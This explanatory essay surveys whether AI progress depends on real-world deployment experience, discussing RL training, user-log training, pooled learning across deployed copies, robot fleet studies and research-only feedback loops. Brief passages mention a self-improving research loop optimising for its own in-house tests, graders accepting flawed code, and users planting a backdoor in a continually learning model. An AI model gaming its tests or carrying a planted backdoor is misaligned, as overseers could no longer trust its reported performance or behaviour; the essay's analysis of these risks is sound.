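# Real-world deployment experience as a source of AI capability gains

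## What deployment experience is and how models learn today

*Deployment experience* is the data, feedback and task outcomes that arise because people or organisations use an AI system for real work. For example, a programmer may throw out the code a model proposed and ask again in different words, or an accountant may discover in April that the spreadsheet the model built in January cannot take a new cost centre. Today, developers train AI models mostly on material that exists before anyone uses the model, such as web pages, source code, worked examples from paid experts and exercises with known answers.

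AI forecasters disagree about how much future progress depends on deployment experience. AI companies already use their own models to speed up research, and some forecasters expect that work to produce far more capable systems inside a few data centres before most of the economy has changed much. Others think a model can't learn to run a factory from inside a data centre, just as a person couldn't learn to run one from inside a library. If they are right, much of the progress that matters will be slow and fairly public, and AI companies will badly need the records of real work that firms and governments hold.

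### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights store whatever the model has learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which developers set the weights.

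Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them at one site in Texas for its GPT-6 Astra, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but will continue a question with another question as readily as it will answer it.

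The developer next trains the model on demonstrations, each pairing a request with the reply a skilled person would give. People then compare several of the model's replies and mark the best one, and training adjusts the weights to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. These people are often paid raters who work through prepared requests. Their judgments are human feedback but not deployment experience, because the raters don't need the answers for anything.

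Training on preferences is one form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that earned a higher reward. Another form, which developers now use heavily, replaces the human judge with an automatic check, whose result is a *verifiable reward*. To repair a bug, for example, the model reads files, edits some of them and runs commands, and the record of this sequence is a *trajectory*. A program then runs the project's tests, and the trajectory earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful trajectories more likely. The files, tools, tasks and scoring rule together make up an *RL environment*. A company can run an environment millions of times without any customers. But somebody has to know how to write the check, which helps explain why the *International AI Safety Report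 2026* places the clearest gains of recent "reasoning" models in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where a program can verify the steps.

After a company releases a model, the weights usually stay fixed until the next version. If a user corrects a mistake, the rest of that conversation improves because the correction remains in the text the model reads before each reply. In a new conversation, the same model may well repeat the mistake. Companies do update released systems, by further fine-tuning or by connecting the model to a database of recent facts, but engineers carry out those updates at intervals they choose. *Continual learning*, in which a system makes lasting improvements from its own experience without a separate training run, is still mostly a research aim.

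### How use can feed back into capability

The simplest way to improve a model from deployment is to keep the logs and train on them. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agree. heise online's *Opt-out required* reported that the company had until then set itself apart from competitors by not training on such chats. The change doesn't apply to business plans or API access, so it excludes much of the most interesting work, such as a bank's financial models or an insurer's claims files.

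Nobody outside the companies can say how much these logs contribute. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what developers disclose, and the summaries that follow it confirm that developers train on such logs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, puts the text in the training corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists users' chats and coding sessions among the sources, where users have allowed it or sent feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) has "No" ticked for data from users' interactions with the model and "Yes" for data from the company's other products, with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex as the examples. The "Yes" presumably refers to conversations with earlier models, since GPT-5.2 had no public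 users before its release. Neither summary gives the share of training data that comes from users. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation of Anthropic's summary, gives it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, not listing the services from which it collects user data.

A company can also train a model on users' reactions, as Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does with its Composer model. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, converts users' responses into a reward signal, and adjusts the weights. It tracks, for example, whether a user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can ship a new version this way as often as every five hours, which makes Composer an exception to the rule about fixed weights.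 Cursor does most of its RL in simulation, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its efforts to make simulated problems resemble those of real users. Jackson and colleagues, however, consider users much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

The outcome of a task shows whether the work held up, whereas a reaction records what someone thought at the time. When a coding agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) changes a file, Cursor can check later whether the change is still in the project's code. This tests the change without anyone having to write a test. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work for hours in the background to yield less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result.

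Failures are another channel, because developers can turn them into tests and RL environments. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), an essayist sceptical of rapid progress inside the laboratory, relays an account from Mechanize, a startup that builds such environments. The company says one engineer spends a week building an environment to patch one failure observed in a leading model. Engineers will find plenty of failures by setting the model hard tasks in the office. Real-world use adds failures that nobody in the office would have thought to look for. Much of the disagreement over deployment experience is about how many of those there are.

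Notes and memory work differently because they don't change the model's weights. Developers give agents a memory tool, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists with web browsers and computer interfaces as part of the software around the model. An agent working on a firm's code might record that one test fails whenever the office network is slow, then read that note before the next session, which makes the system more useful to that firm. A copy of the same model at another firm doesn't benefit unless someone combines what the separate copies have learned into one model that they all use, which is called *pooling*.

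Use also brings in revenue, which pays for computing power (*compute*), and more compute makes better models. This effect is easy to mistake for learning from use, but a company with rich backers and no customers could buy the same chips and train on them just as well. Money can even buy something close to experience. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create training data representing real knowledge work, with no client waiting for the result. So when a company with a popular product also has a strong model, the popularity may have helped by providing logs, by providing revenue, or hardly at all.

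### Quantity, quality and coverage of data

The claim that a model lacks data can mean several things. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes them using categories he credits to Herbie Bradley.

*Quantity* means more of the kinds of data the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding environments of the same difficulty. *Quality* means teaching the same skills from better examples. A developer could do this by adding an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or by deleting the worst of the existing data. *Coverage* means adding knowledge and skills that the dataset does not contain at all. Davidson's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory, and the steps an expert takes to build a financial model in Excel, where the earlier data showed only finished models.

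The Excel example shows that a large dataset can still omit how the work was done. Finished spreadsheets are abundant, but they don't record the analyst's false starts, checks, or decision that the client's figures could not be right. Reed thinks most of the economy is like this, with plenty of text about each task and hardly any record of somebody doing it.

Deployment experience supplies quantity, quality and coverage unevenly. Millions of chats provide quantity at almost no cost. Quality is less reliable, because people tend to ask about things they don't know well, and a thumbs-up from someone who cannot judge the answer is weak evidence that it is good. Coverage is the strongest argument for deployment experience. Nobody has written down the quirks of one insurer's ageing claims software, but a model that works with it will encounter them. But a gap in coverage doesn't by itself prove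 that deployment is needed, since a company could instead pay the insurer's staff to record their screens.

### The research-only loop

The main alternative to learning from use is a feedback loop that runs on research alone. Once an AI company's models could propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results as well as its researchers, the company would set many copies to work. They would find better network designs, training methods and ways of producing training data, which the company would use to build a stronger model that does better research. The stock of chips would stay roughly the same, and hardly anyone outside the company would need to use the models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, though they expect that in reality hardware would keep growing.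 If the improvements come faster and faster, the literature calls the result a *software-only intelligence explosion*. Whether they would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the models get better at finding them.

The loop does involve one kind of deployment, because a company that gives AI research to its own models is deploying them internally on real work. Davidson emphasizes this in the Forethought essay. If a model is weak at some research task, the company can watch it fail on the job and build demonstrations or environments that target the weakness. Anthropic already states that it may train on data derived from its employees' use of internal-only versions. The loop does not include wide deployment in places like hospitals, factories and tax offices, where a model would encounter other kinds of work. Davidson places that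 in a later phase, when AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about those jobs.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about deployment experience tend to shift between three questions: whether it helps, whether it is necessary, and how long it takes to get. Answering one does very little to answer the others.

Whether learning from users helps is the easiest question to test, because a company can compare a model that learned from users with one that did not. Cursor ran such a comparison for Composer 1.5. Jackson and colleagues report that agents' edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These are the company's figures about its own product, but there is no strong reason to doubt the effect. The comparison doesn't show whether a better simulator or another month of ordinary training would have achieved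 as much.

It is much harder to show that deployment experience is necessary, because one would have to rule out every substitute: simulated tasks, synthetic data (training data that a model produces), hired experts, and a learner with far better *sample efficiency*, meaning one that needs far less data to acquire a skill. The answer also depends on what the experience is supposed to be necessary for. Reed claims that superintelligence across all domains will depend on deploying AI throughout the economy. Davidson denies that a research-only loop needs this, but grants that AI would still need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. They therefore disagree less than they seem to about a job such as running a large company. Their remaining disagreement is over whether research in a data centre can produce a learner that would need only a little of that data and could gather it after starting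 the job.

Even if deployment experience is indispensable, it would barely slow AI progress if developers could get it quickly. The Forethought essay gives a rough calculation for the favourable case, in which 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear head cameras. After four months, the developer has some 300 years of working experience in each occupation. Davidson worries more that organisations will refuse to share their data, because for many of them it keeps competitors out. The recordings are also not strictly deployment experience, because no AI takes part in the work. They would show how a person does the job but not where the AI goes wrong at it. Recording more people also doesn't shorten the wait for a result. Reed thinks the learning that counts has to happen "in serial time", one step after another, as customers and competitors respond to what the AI has done.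 A developer that wants its model to learn whether a two-year business plan works has to wait two years, even if it watches a thousand companies try one.

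## The view that most skills can only be learned in deployment

Reed's remark about serial time comes from his May 2026 argument against a view that many people in the AI industry take for granted. They expect a research-only loop to produce, in a year or so, a system that outdoes people at everything, including jobs it has never done. Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but he doubts that the result could cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

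Reed argues that it's impossible to get good at most things without practice, and that to practise, a model needs data that AI companies don't have. For most tasks, nobody has it, so a model that could learn from less data wouldn't solve the problem. He thinks simulated tasks can't supply this data either, because a company couldn't tell whether its simulation rewarded the right thing, and because some of the data exists only once people in a market make choices. He concludes that the data will have to come from using AI throughout the economy. Reed warns readers that he often makes his claims flippantly, and he calls the claim about missing data partly a guess. He recorded a narration of the essay in August 2026, with the argument essentially unchanged.

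### Practice

Reed cites the unevenness of models' abilities as evidence that they need practice. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet be far from able to practise law, and it can still lose at tic-tac-toe. These gaps would be hard to explain if training built up a single general ability. Reed thinks models instead get good at what they practise in training. He adds that AI companies have used RL heavily for well over a year, and that if it produced broad skills, they would have shown it more clearly by now.

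This is an empirical claim about present training methods, and better methods could make it false. Even Davidson, who rejects most of Reed's conclusion, grants in the Forethought essay that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. But the unevenness has other possible explanations. A bar exam is short and has a marking scheme, whereas a lawsuit can run for years, with documents that turn up late and a client who changes her mind. A model might fail at the lawsuit because it loses track of what it is doing on any long task. If so, practice at long tasks in another trade would help. We can't tell from bar exam scores which explanation is right. Even if practice is essential, it doesn't have to happen on the job, just as pilots do much of their practice in simulators.

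### Chess commentary and chess games

Reed compares training a model on text about work, without records of people doing it, to training AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. A model trained on commentary would learn to write that White has lasting pressure on the queenside, because training rewards it for sentences that resemble a commentator's. It would never have to choose a move and then lose because of it. Reed sees the same thing with Dominion, a card game that Claude writes about compellingly but, he says, isn't great at playing.

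Reed's main exception is programming, because the text of a program is the work itself and the internet is full of it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in coding models would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other kinds of work are in that position today.

The chess comparison explains well why describing differs from doing, but it only partly supports Reed's view. AlphaZero learned without users, from games it played against itself on a computer, where the rules determine who wins. The comparison therefore shows that a learner needs attempts with outcomes, but Reed needs a separate argument that those attempts must be made in the real world.

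Whether the records are missing depends on how much AI companies spend to create them. OpenAI already pays professionals for demonstrations, including former investment bankers according to reports that Davidson cites, and these provide some of the records without any deployment. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could go further by building its own factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be so expensive that the company's involvement in the real economy would still determine the pace of progress. That is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that AI companies need some access to real work, and that wide deployment is one way to get it.

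Reed has two objections to the hope that better sample efficiency will make learning in deployment unnecessary. First, models have come to do more with the same computing power, but much of that improvement seems to come from better data rather than better algorithms. Second, a thousandfold improvement in how well a learner uses data doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

The arithmetic is right, but the amount is rarely zero for long. A new employee has usually never seen a recording of her predecessor at work. She reads the manual, watches a colleague for a week, and makes mistakes that somebody catches. An AI system that learned as she does could start the job knowing little about it. Reed anticipates this objection and replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell a good method of learning on the job from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That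 reply is also an empirical claim, and if it is wrong, the missing records matter much less.

### Tests that nobody outside the laboratory has checked

Reed doubts that an AI company could write a good scoring rule for work it doesn't understand. He imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to improve its successor's ability to become President of the United States. Claude 8 changes the training method, runs an in-house test of presidential skill, and keeps the change if the score goes up. After many rounds, Claude 9 is very good at whatever the test measures, but nobody knows whether it could win an election, because no voters were involved.

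Reed calls this outcome a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He predicts that an isolated research loop would appear to be approaching superintelligence while actually optimising for its own tests. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the sceptics' version of the problem as a catch-22, in which present models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have such data.

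This part of the argument is partly conceptual, because any test leaves something out, more or less by definition. How badly a model goes wrong by training against the test is an empirical question. Reed's main evidence comes from coding, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts. One could check his prediction by comparing a model's in-house scores with its performance in the first weeks of a job it had no data from. He would be right if the scores kept rising but the work didn't improve.

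The prediction applies to an isolated loop, but leading AI companies all have customers, and their own staff use the models. Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Companies can also hire people who know what good work looks like. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, told Transformer that the supply of human experts severely limits how fast it can build them. One of his projects needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre sells environments, so he has some interest in making them sound hard to build. But if he is right, the shortage is of a small number of skilled people, and gaining more users wouldn't fix it.

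Reed has since extended his argument to AI research itself. He told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion from the start, because skills such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips each take real-world experience to learn. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed suspects that an AI company would need months of recordings to begin and that its first attempt to train on them would fail. He suspects that enough small delays like these would stretch the process by several years. These are guesses about speed. Much of the experience he lists also arises inside AI companies, where a research-only loop could use it. Chipmaking experience arises elsewhere, but a research-only loop doesn't need it because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

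### What the market argument proves

Reed's most ambitious reason for doubting simulation comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. They argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and is revealed only by what they buy and sell. Reed applies this to AI companies, arguing that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce data on whether customers want a product, because that depends on choices they haven't made yet. He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy that becomes useless about five minutes into the game.

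This step is conceptual, and it seems right that some data must come from the world. But that doesn't mean the data must come from deploying AI. Human buyers and sellers generate such data every day, and an AI company can buy a supermarket's sales records. Somebody does have to try a product that nobody has offered before, but a trial in one town may be enough.

The argument also conflates information with skill. An experienced founder doesn't know whether her next product will sell, but she is better than a novice at testing it cheaply and noticing when it has flopped. Likewise, nobody at Reed's table can foresee how the game will go, yet somebody wins. Reed lacks experience playing the game, so the example actually supports his point about practice. A lot of work also hardly depends on strangers' preferences, so Hayek's point applies much more to product design, negotiation and election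 campaigns than to running a lathe or closing the month's accounts.

Herbie Bradley, whose categories of data Davidson uses, has a better reason for thinking that deployment itself is necessary. Reed credits him with the idea that the tasks in an economy may shift in response to AI. Suppose companies start using AI to screen job applications. Applicants will soon write for the AI, and old records of how human recruiters chose will no longer match the job. Nobody could have collected the right data beforehand, because applicants changed their behavior only in response to deployment. How much this matters depends on how far the tasks shift, since human recruiters adjust to applicants' new tricks without retraining from scratch.

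Bradley's broader position, as Reed quotes it, is that we shouldn't "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world". Taken literally, this is a modest claim, since Davidson can agree that AI companies depend on the outside world and still think they need only a little from it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similarly moderate case that deployment pays for training, yields useful data and reveals what a model can and can't do in real settings. All of that could be true even if a company with no customers could reach the same capabilities more slowly.

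### Experience in a simulator is still experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, appear to strongly support Reed's view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that progress from imitating people is nearing its limit. They say companies have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that a fixed method of generating synthetic data won't keep up as the model improves. They want agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions. For example, an agent that wrote a cake recipe would learn from someone who baked and tasted the cake, whereas today an expert might judge the recipe just by reading it.

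"Welcome to the Era of Experience" defines experience as data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and the environment can be a piece of software. The paper's leading example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system, with no user involved. The paper also suggests that an agent looking for stronger materials could take its reward from a materials simulator.

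Other passages support Reed. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents, which mastered games in simulators, never progressed to open-ended problems without a precise reward. They also expect real-world trials, such as those for a new drug, to act as a "natural brake" on AI that improves itself. They give strong reasons to prefer experience to imitation, but whether simulated experience is enough seems to depend on the task, particularly on whether a computer can work out the consequences of an action as reliably as it can check a proof.

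Their later ventures seem to differ somewhat on simulation. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, whose founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say the world is far more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which describes the aim as models that learn "through simulation and experience". The phrase is NVIDIA's, so it is weak evidence of Silver's own view.

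### Where AI creates value and where it gets its abilities

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) makes a different argument that is easily mistaken for Reed's. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. They also expect AI to automate those jobs first, because research takes more than abstract reasoning. By their rough count, abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job.

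If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI will be widely used across the economy before it transforms science, and a great deal of deployment experience will exist by then. But it doesn't follow that models will need that experience to improve. A company could train a bookkeeping model entirely on simulated accounts and then earn all its money from using it on real ones. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure. They say that AI research needs data as well as researchers' effort, but by data they mean the results of experiments that AI companies run on their own chips.

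## The view that deployed copies could pool what they learn

If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will spread through ordinary jobs first, millions of copies of the same model could soon be working at different firms. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks those copies could become the main source of further progress. Like Reed, he believes most skill comes from experience, but he draws a much more dramatic conclusion because software can combine experience in ways that people can't.

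### One learner in every job

Patel (2025) set out the idea in a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A model would pick up his preferences halfway through a session but lose them when the session ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things as they worked. Patel concluded that continual learning was the main thing the models lacked, and gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

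Once AI can do that, Patel argues, copies will go into different jobs, learn them, and merge what they have learned. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks the model could quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. This is a *broad intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating capability growth driven by many deployed copies that learn on the job and share what they learn. It could happen even if a research-only loop failed completely.

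The argument combines a claim about breadth with a claim about acceleration. The claim about breadth is fairly convincing. No person can be a tax lawyer, an anaesthetist and a structural engineer, and a model that was all of them would be superhuman even if it were only average at each. But learning the jobs that already exist is a finite task. For growth to keep accelerating, better copies would have to be given more work, and that work would have to improve them enough to be given still more. Patel's June essay doesn't argue that this would happen.

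Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the explosion might also be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of compute. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. So a system that learned as efficiently as the best people, with no more compute per example, would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt inferred that AI will either need more examples than people do or use more compute on each one.

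### How the pool might work

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passed on a more specific proposal from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. Agents would do particular jobs and learn continually, each with a general reasoning core and the knowledge its job requires. They would bring their experience back to a central "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them in periodic batches by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

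Batches would at least let engineers inspect the experience before it reached every customer. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel worries that users could plant a backdoor in a model that learns from all of them. He also concedes that merging many separately updated copies may be technically harder than updating one customer's copy, though he expects someone to solve the problem.

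Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress in AI has really been progress in data. If so, a stream of good records from real jobs could improve a model a lot without new algorithms. But he also thinks the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert-written examples show that current models lack the core of learning that his returning agents would need.

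Copies could pool what they learn before that core exists. A comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a version in which new training runs add the skills the copies lack, so the copies don't have to learn on the job. The comment appears to be by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It closely follows his signed reply to the June essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. In that reply he gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He expected developers to get there gradually, by fine-tuning a model on data from real jobs every week and eventually every day.

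The December comment describes a scenario in which a large group of AI agents works as a kind of corporation inside the AI company. The agents read the records of other copies' work, talk to customers, and find a missing skill that keeps causing trouble. They then use the equivalent of thousands of engineers to build RL environments for that skill, and retrain the model. The model might still need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at a job, but 10,000 copies gathering data at a human pace would collect that much in a tenth of the time a person would take to learn the job. The comment makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

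This managed collective seems closer to existing than Patel's version, because AI companies already do each of these things with human engineers. It may also need less deployment, since a few dozen recorded failures could be enough to reveal a missing skill, which the model can then practise in simulation. However, Reed's objections about scoring rules and slow results would apply to it too.

### What many copies would see

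A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates what pooling could add. Suppose that an awkward event, such as a supplier changing its bank details on the day it owes a refund, turns up once in a million tasks. A copy that does 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it. If 1,000 copies do 1,000 tasks each, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000000}$, or about 63%.

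A single event this rare hardly matters, but a job may include many of them. If there are 10,000 different ones, about 1% of all tasks will involve one. A copy working alone will have encountered about ten of the 10,000, while the pooled copies will have encountered about 6,300. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the system detects each event, that one example is enough to learn from, and that firms allow the lesson to be shared outside the company. If the model needs 100 examples of each event, the pool will need about 100,000 copies.

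The second calculation is about diminishing returns. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth will see anything important that all the others missed. He suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies. If the error rate is proportional to the number of copies to the power −0.3, then multiplying the number of copies by ten roughly halves the error rate, since 10 to the power −0.3 is about 0.5. If a copy learning alone gets 20% of its tasks wrong, a pool of ten would get 10% wrong, a pool of 1,000 would get 2.5% wrong, and a pool of a million about 0.3%.

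The pool never stops improving, but each halving of its error rate takes ten times as many copies as the one before. To keep up the pace, each halving would have to bring in ten times as much work. If it brought in only five times as much, the next improvement would be smaller, and the loop would gradually run down. Tenfold growth is demanding but perhaps not impossible, because demand could jump once errors are rare enough. Many firms won't leave an AI bookkeeper unsupervised if it gets one entry in 40 wrong, but they might if it gets one in 300 wrong. The curve's exponent is also a guess, and a steeper curve would make the loop easier to sustain.

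### Would the leader pull away?

In December 2025 Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market. He thought the ability would improve gradually, as in-context learning (picking up a task from the text the model is given) has done since GPT-3, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to try the first crude version, work out how it was done, and soon release a slightly better one. He also noted that earlier supposed self-reinforcing advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition between AI companies.

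By August 2026 Patel was predicting that the returns to being ahead "will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training. The best model would attract more work and harder work, and the feedback would improve it further. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* uses Anthropic's Mythos as an example of what a company would lose by delaying release. Anthropic used the model internally from February and released it to the public in June, which under continual learning would have meant giving up four months of experience. Patel also expects continual learning to give leading companies a clear defence against competitors, because a customer who switched would lose an assistant with months of knowledge about the customer's organisation.

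The prediction about switching is consistent with what he said in December. A firm will pay to keep an assistant that knows which invoices its finance director always queries. But this advantage comes from what the model has learned about one customer, and it would exist even if the AI company never pooled what its copies learned. It earns the AI company more money without directly making the model better at work for other customers.

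Diminishing returns are harder to reconcile with a growing lead in capability. Under the power law above, a company with twice its rival's deployment makes only about 19% fewer errors. If both companies' deployments then grow tenfold, the gap between their error rates halves. The leader would pull away only if many customers switched in response to small differences, or if the work had so many rare events that extra copies kept learning important things.

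Patel could reply that rivals can copy a method much more easily than millions of sessions of real work. This is a good point, and it removes the outright contradiction, since in December he was mostly discussing rivals copying the method. But it doesn't address his other December observation, that chat data hadn't given anyone a lasting advantage. The August prediction holds only if data from real jobs is far more valuable than chats, or if continual learning makes far better use of it. Either could be true, but Patel gives little evidence for them. Together, his two essays make a stronger case for loyal customers than for a runaway lead in capability.

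### Robots that learn from each other

Robotics offers some of the clearest evidence on pooling, because researchers can put the same model on many machines and count how often each one fails. An early example is *$\pi_{0.6}^*$* (2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robots attempted a task, and people sometimes stepped in to correct them. A second model estimated which actions had gone better than expected, and training made the robots favour those actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a cycle of collecting a batch of experience, updating the model, and checking the result on the robot, which resembles Millidge's batches on a small scale. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.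 But Physical Intelligence specialised the model for each task, so it didn't test merging what robots had learned in different jobs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, came closer to that. They put one shared model on 16 two-armed robots made by AGIBOT, where most of the team works. Some robots restocked grocery shelves while others brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes. As they worked, all of them sent their attempts, including failures and human corrections, to a central computer and fetched updated versions of the model. The online stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience.

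The average score across the eight tasks was 0.76 for a model trained only on demonstrations, 0.88 after RL on previously recorded data, and 0.95 after the online stage. The scores include partial credit, so 0.95 isn't quite a success rate. Most of the online gain came from the four long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The main comparison is with other training methods, so it doesn't show whether learning to make tea helped the robots stock shelves. Patel's argument doesn't strictly depend on such transfer, since a model that only collected separate skills would still become very broad, but transfer would make pooling much more powerful.

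*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests the effect of fleet size. AGIBOT robots first learned five tabletop tasks from human demonstrations and corrections. They then practised on their own, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the training system searched the pooled data for similar situations in successful attempts, including those by other robots, and trained the shared model more heavily on those moments. The researchers tested the model in 120 trials per task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, which was 16.7 percentage points higher than when people operated the robots remotely.

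The hardest test of scale was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. The success rate was 79.2% at the start, 86.7% after training with 16 robots, and 98.3% after training with 96. With six times as many robots, failures fell from 16 in 120 trials to two, a much steeper fall than the −0.3 power law would give. Two failures are too few to fit a curve to, but the results show no sign that returns had run out by 96 robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had more data in total, and fewer robots working for longer might have produced the same improvement.

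Merging experience doesn't automatically make a model better, even when every example in the pool is a success. With only eight robots, performance on both phone packing and stool assembly ended up worse than it had started, possibly because the robots' successes didn't cover enough of the situations in which they failed. How the system used the pool also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained on randomly chosen successes from 16 robots, without matching them to failures, phone packing fell to 64.2%, well below where it began.

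These robots repeated set tasks while people tidied up after them. A company could run a fleet like that in its own warehouse, so the results are better evidence for pooled practice than for wide deployment. The robots are also a long way from the learner Patel has in mind. He points out that people need very little training to operate today's robots remotely. He takes the need to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry as a sign that nobody has built such a learner yet.

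## The view that research inside the laboratory can come first

In the Forethought essay, published in September 2026, Tom Davidson argues that AI systems doing AI research in a data centre will probably find a way of learning that needs no more data than a person does. That would give AI the learning ability Patel is waiting for, and AI could then pick up ordinary jobs from modest amounts of data. On this view, AI can learn how to learn without being deployed in the economy. It needs deployment only for the details of each job, and most of those can wait until the research is done.

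### Three phases

Davidson expects progress in three rough phases. First, companies keep scaling up their models and training until AI matches people at AI research. Next, in the research-only loop, AI gets better at AI research very quickly, but perhaps much more slowly at most other work. Last, companies deploy AI widely, and it learns the economy's other jobs. He expects the phases to overlap, and if the loop never takes off, AI will spread while it is still improving.

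In Davidson's scheme, the loop begins when AI reaches parity with human researchers. At that point an AI company would progress about as fast using only its AIs as it would using only its people, if they had no help from AI developed after 2020. Together they would do far better than either alone, since the AIs are fast and numerous while people still have better judgement. In a note to the Forethought essay, Davidson illustrates the effect with numbers he calls very rough. He supposes that research labour has by then grown tenfold. If about half of progress comes from labour and the rest from compute, software improves roughly three times as fast, because $10^{0.5}$ is about 3.2.

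During the loop, the company trains its models for AI research and related skills such as mathematics and software engineering. A model could therefore be very good at designing neural networks but lack information about how a particular hospital schedules its operations. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the loop, if firms gave it the data.

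### The learner and what it has learned

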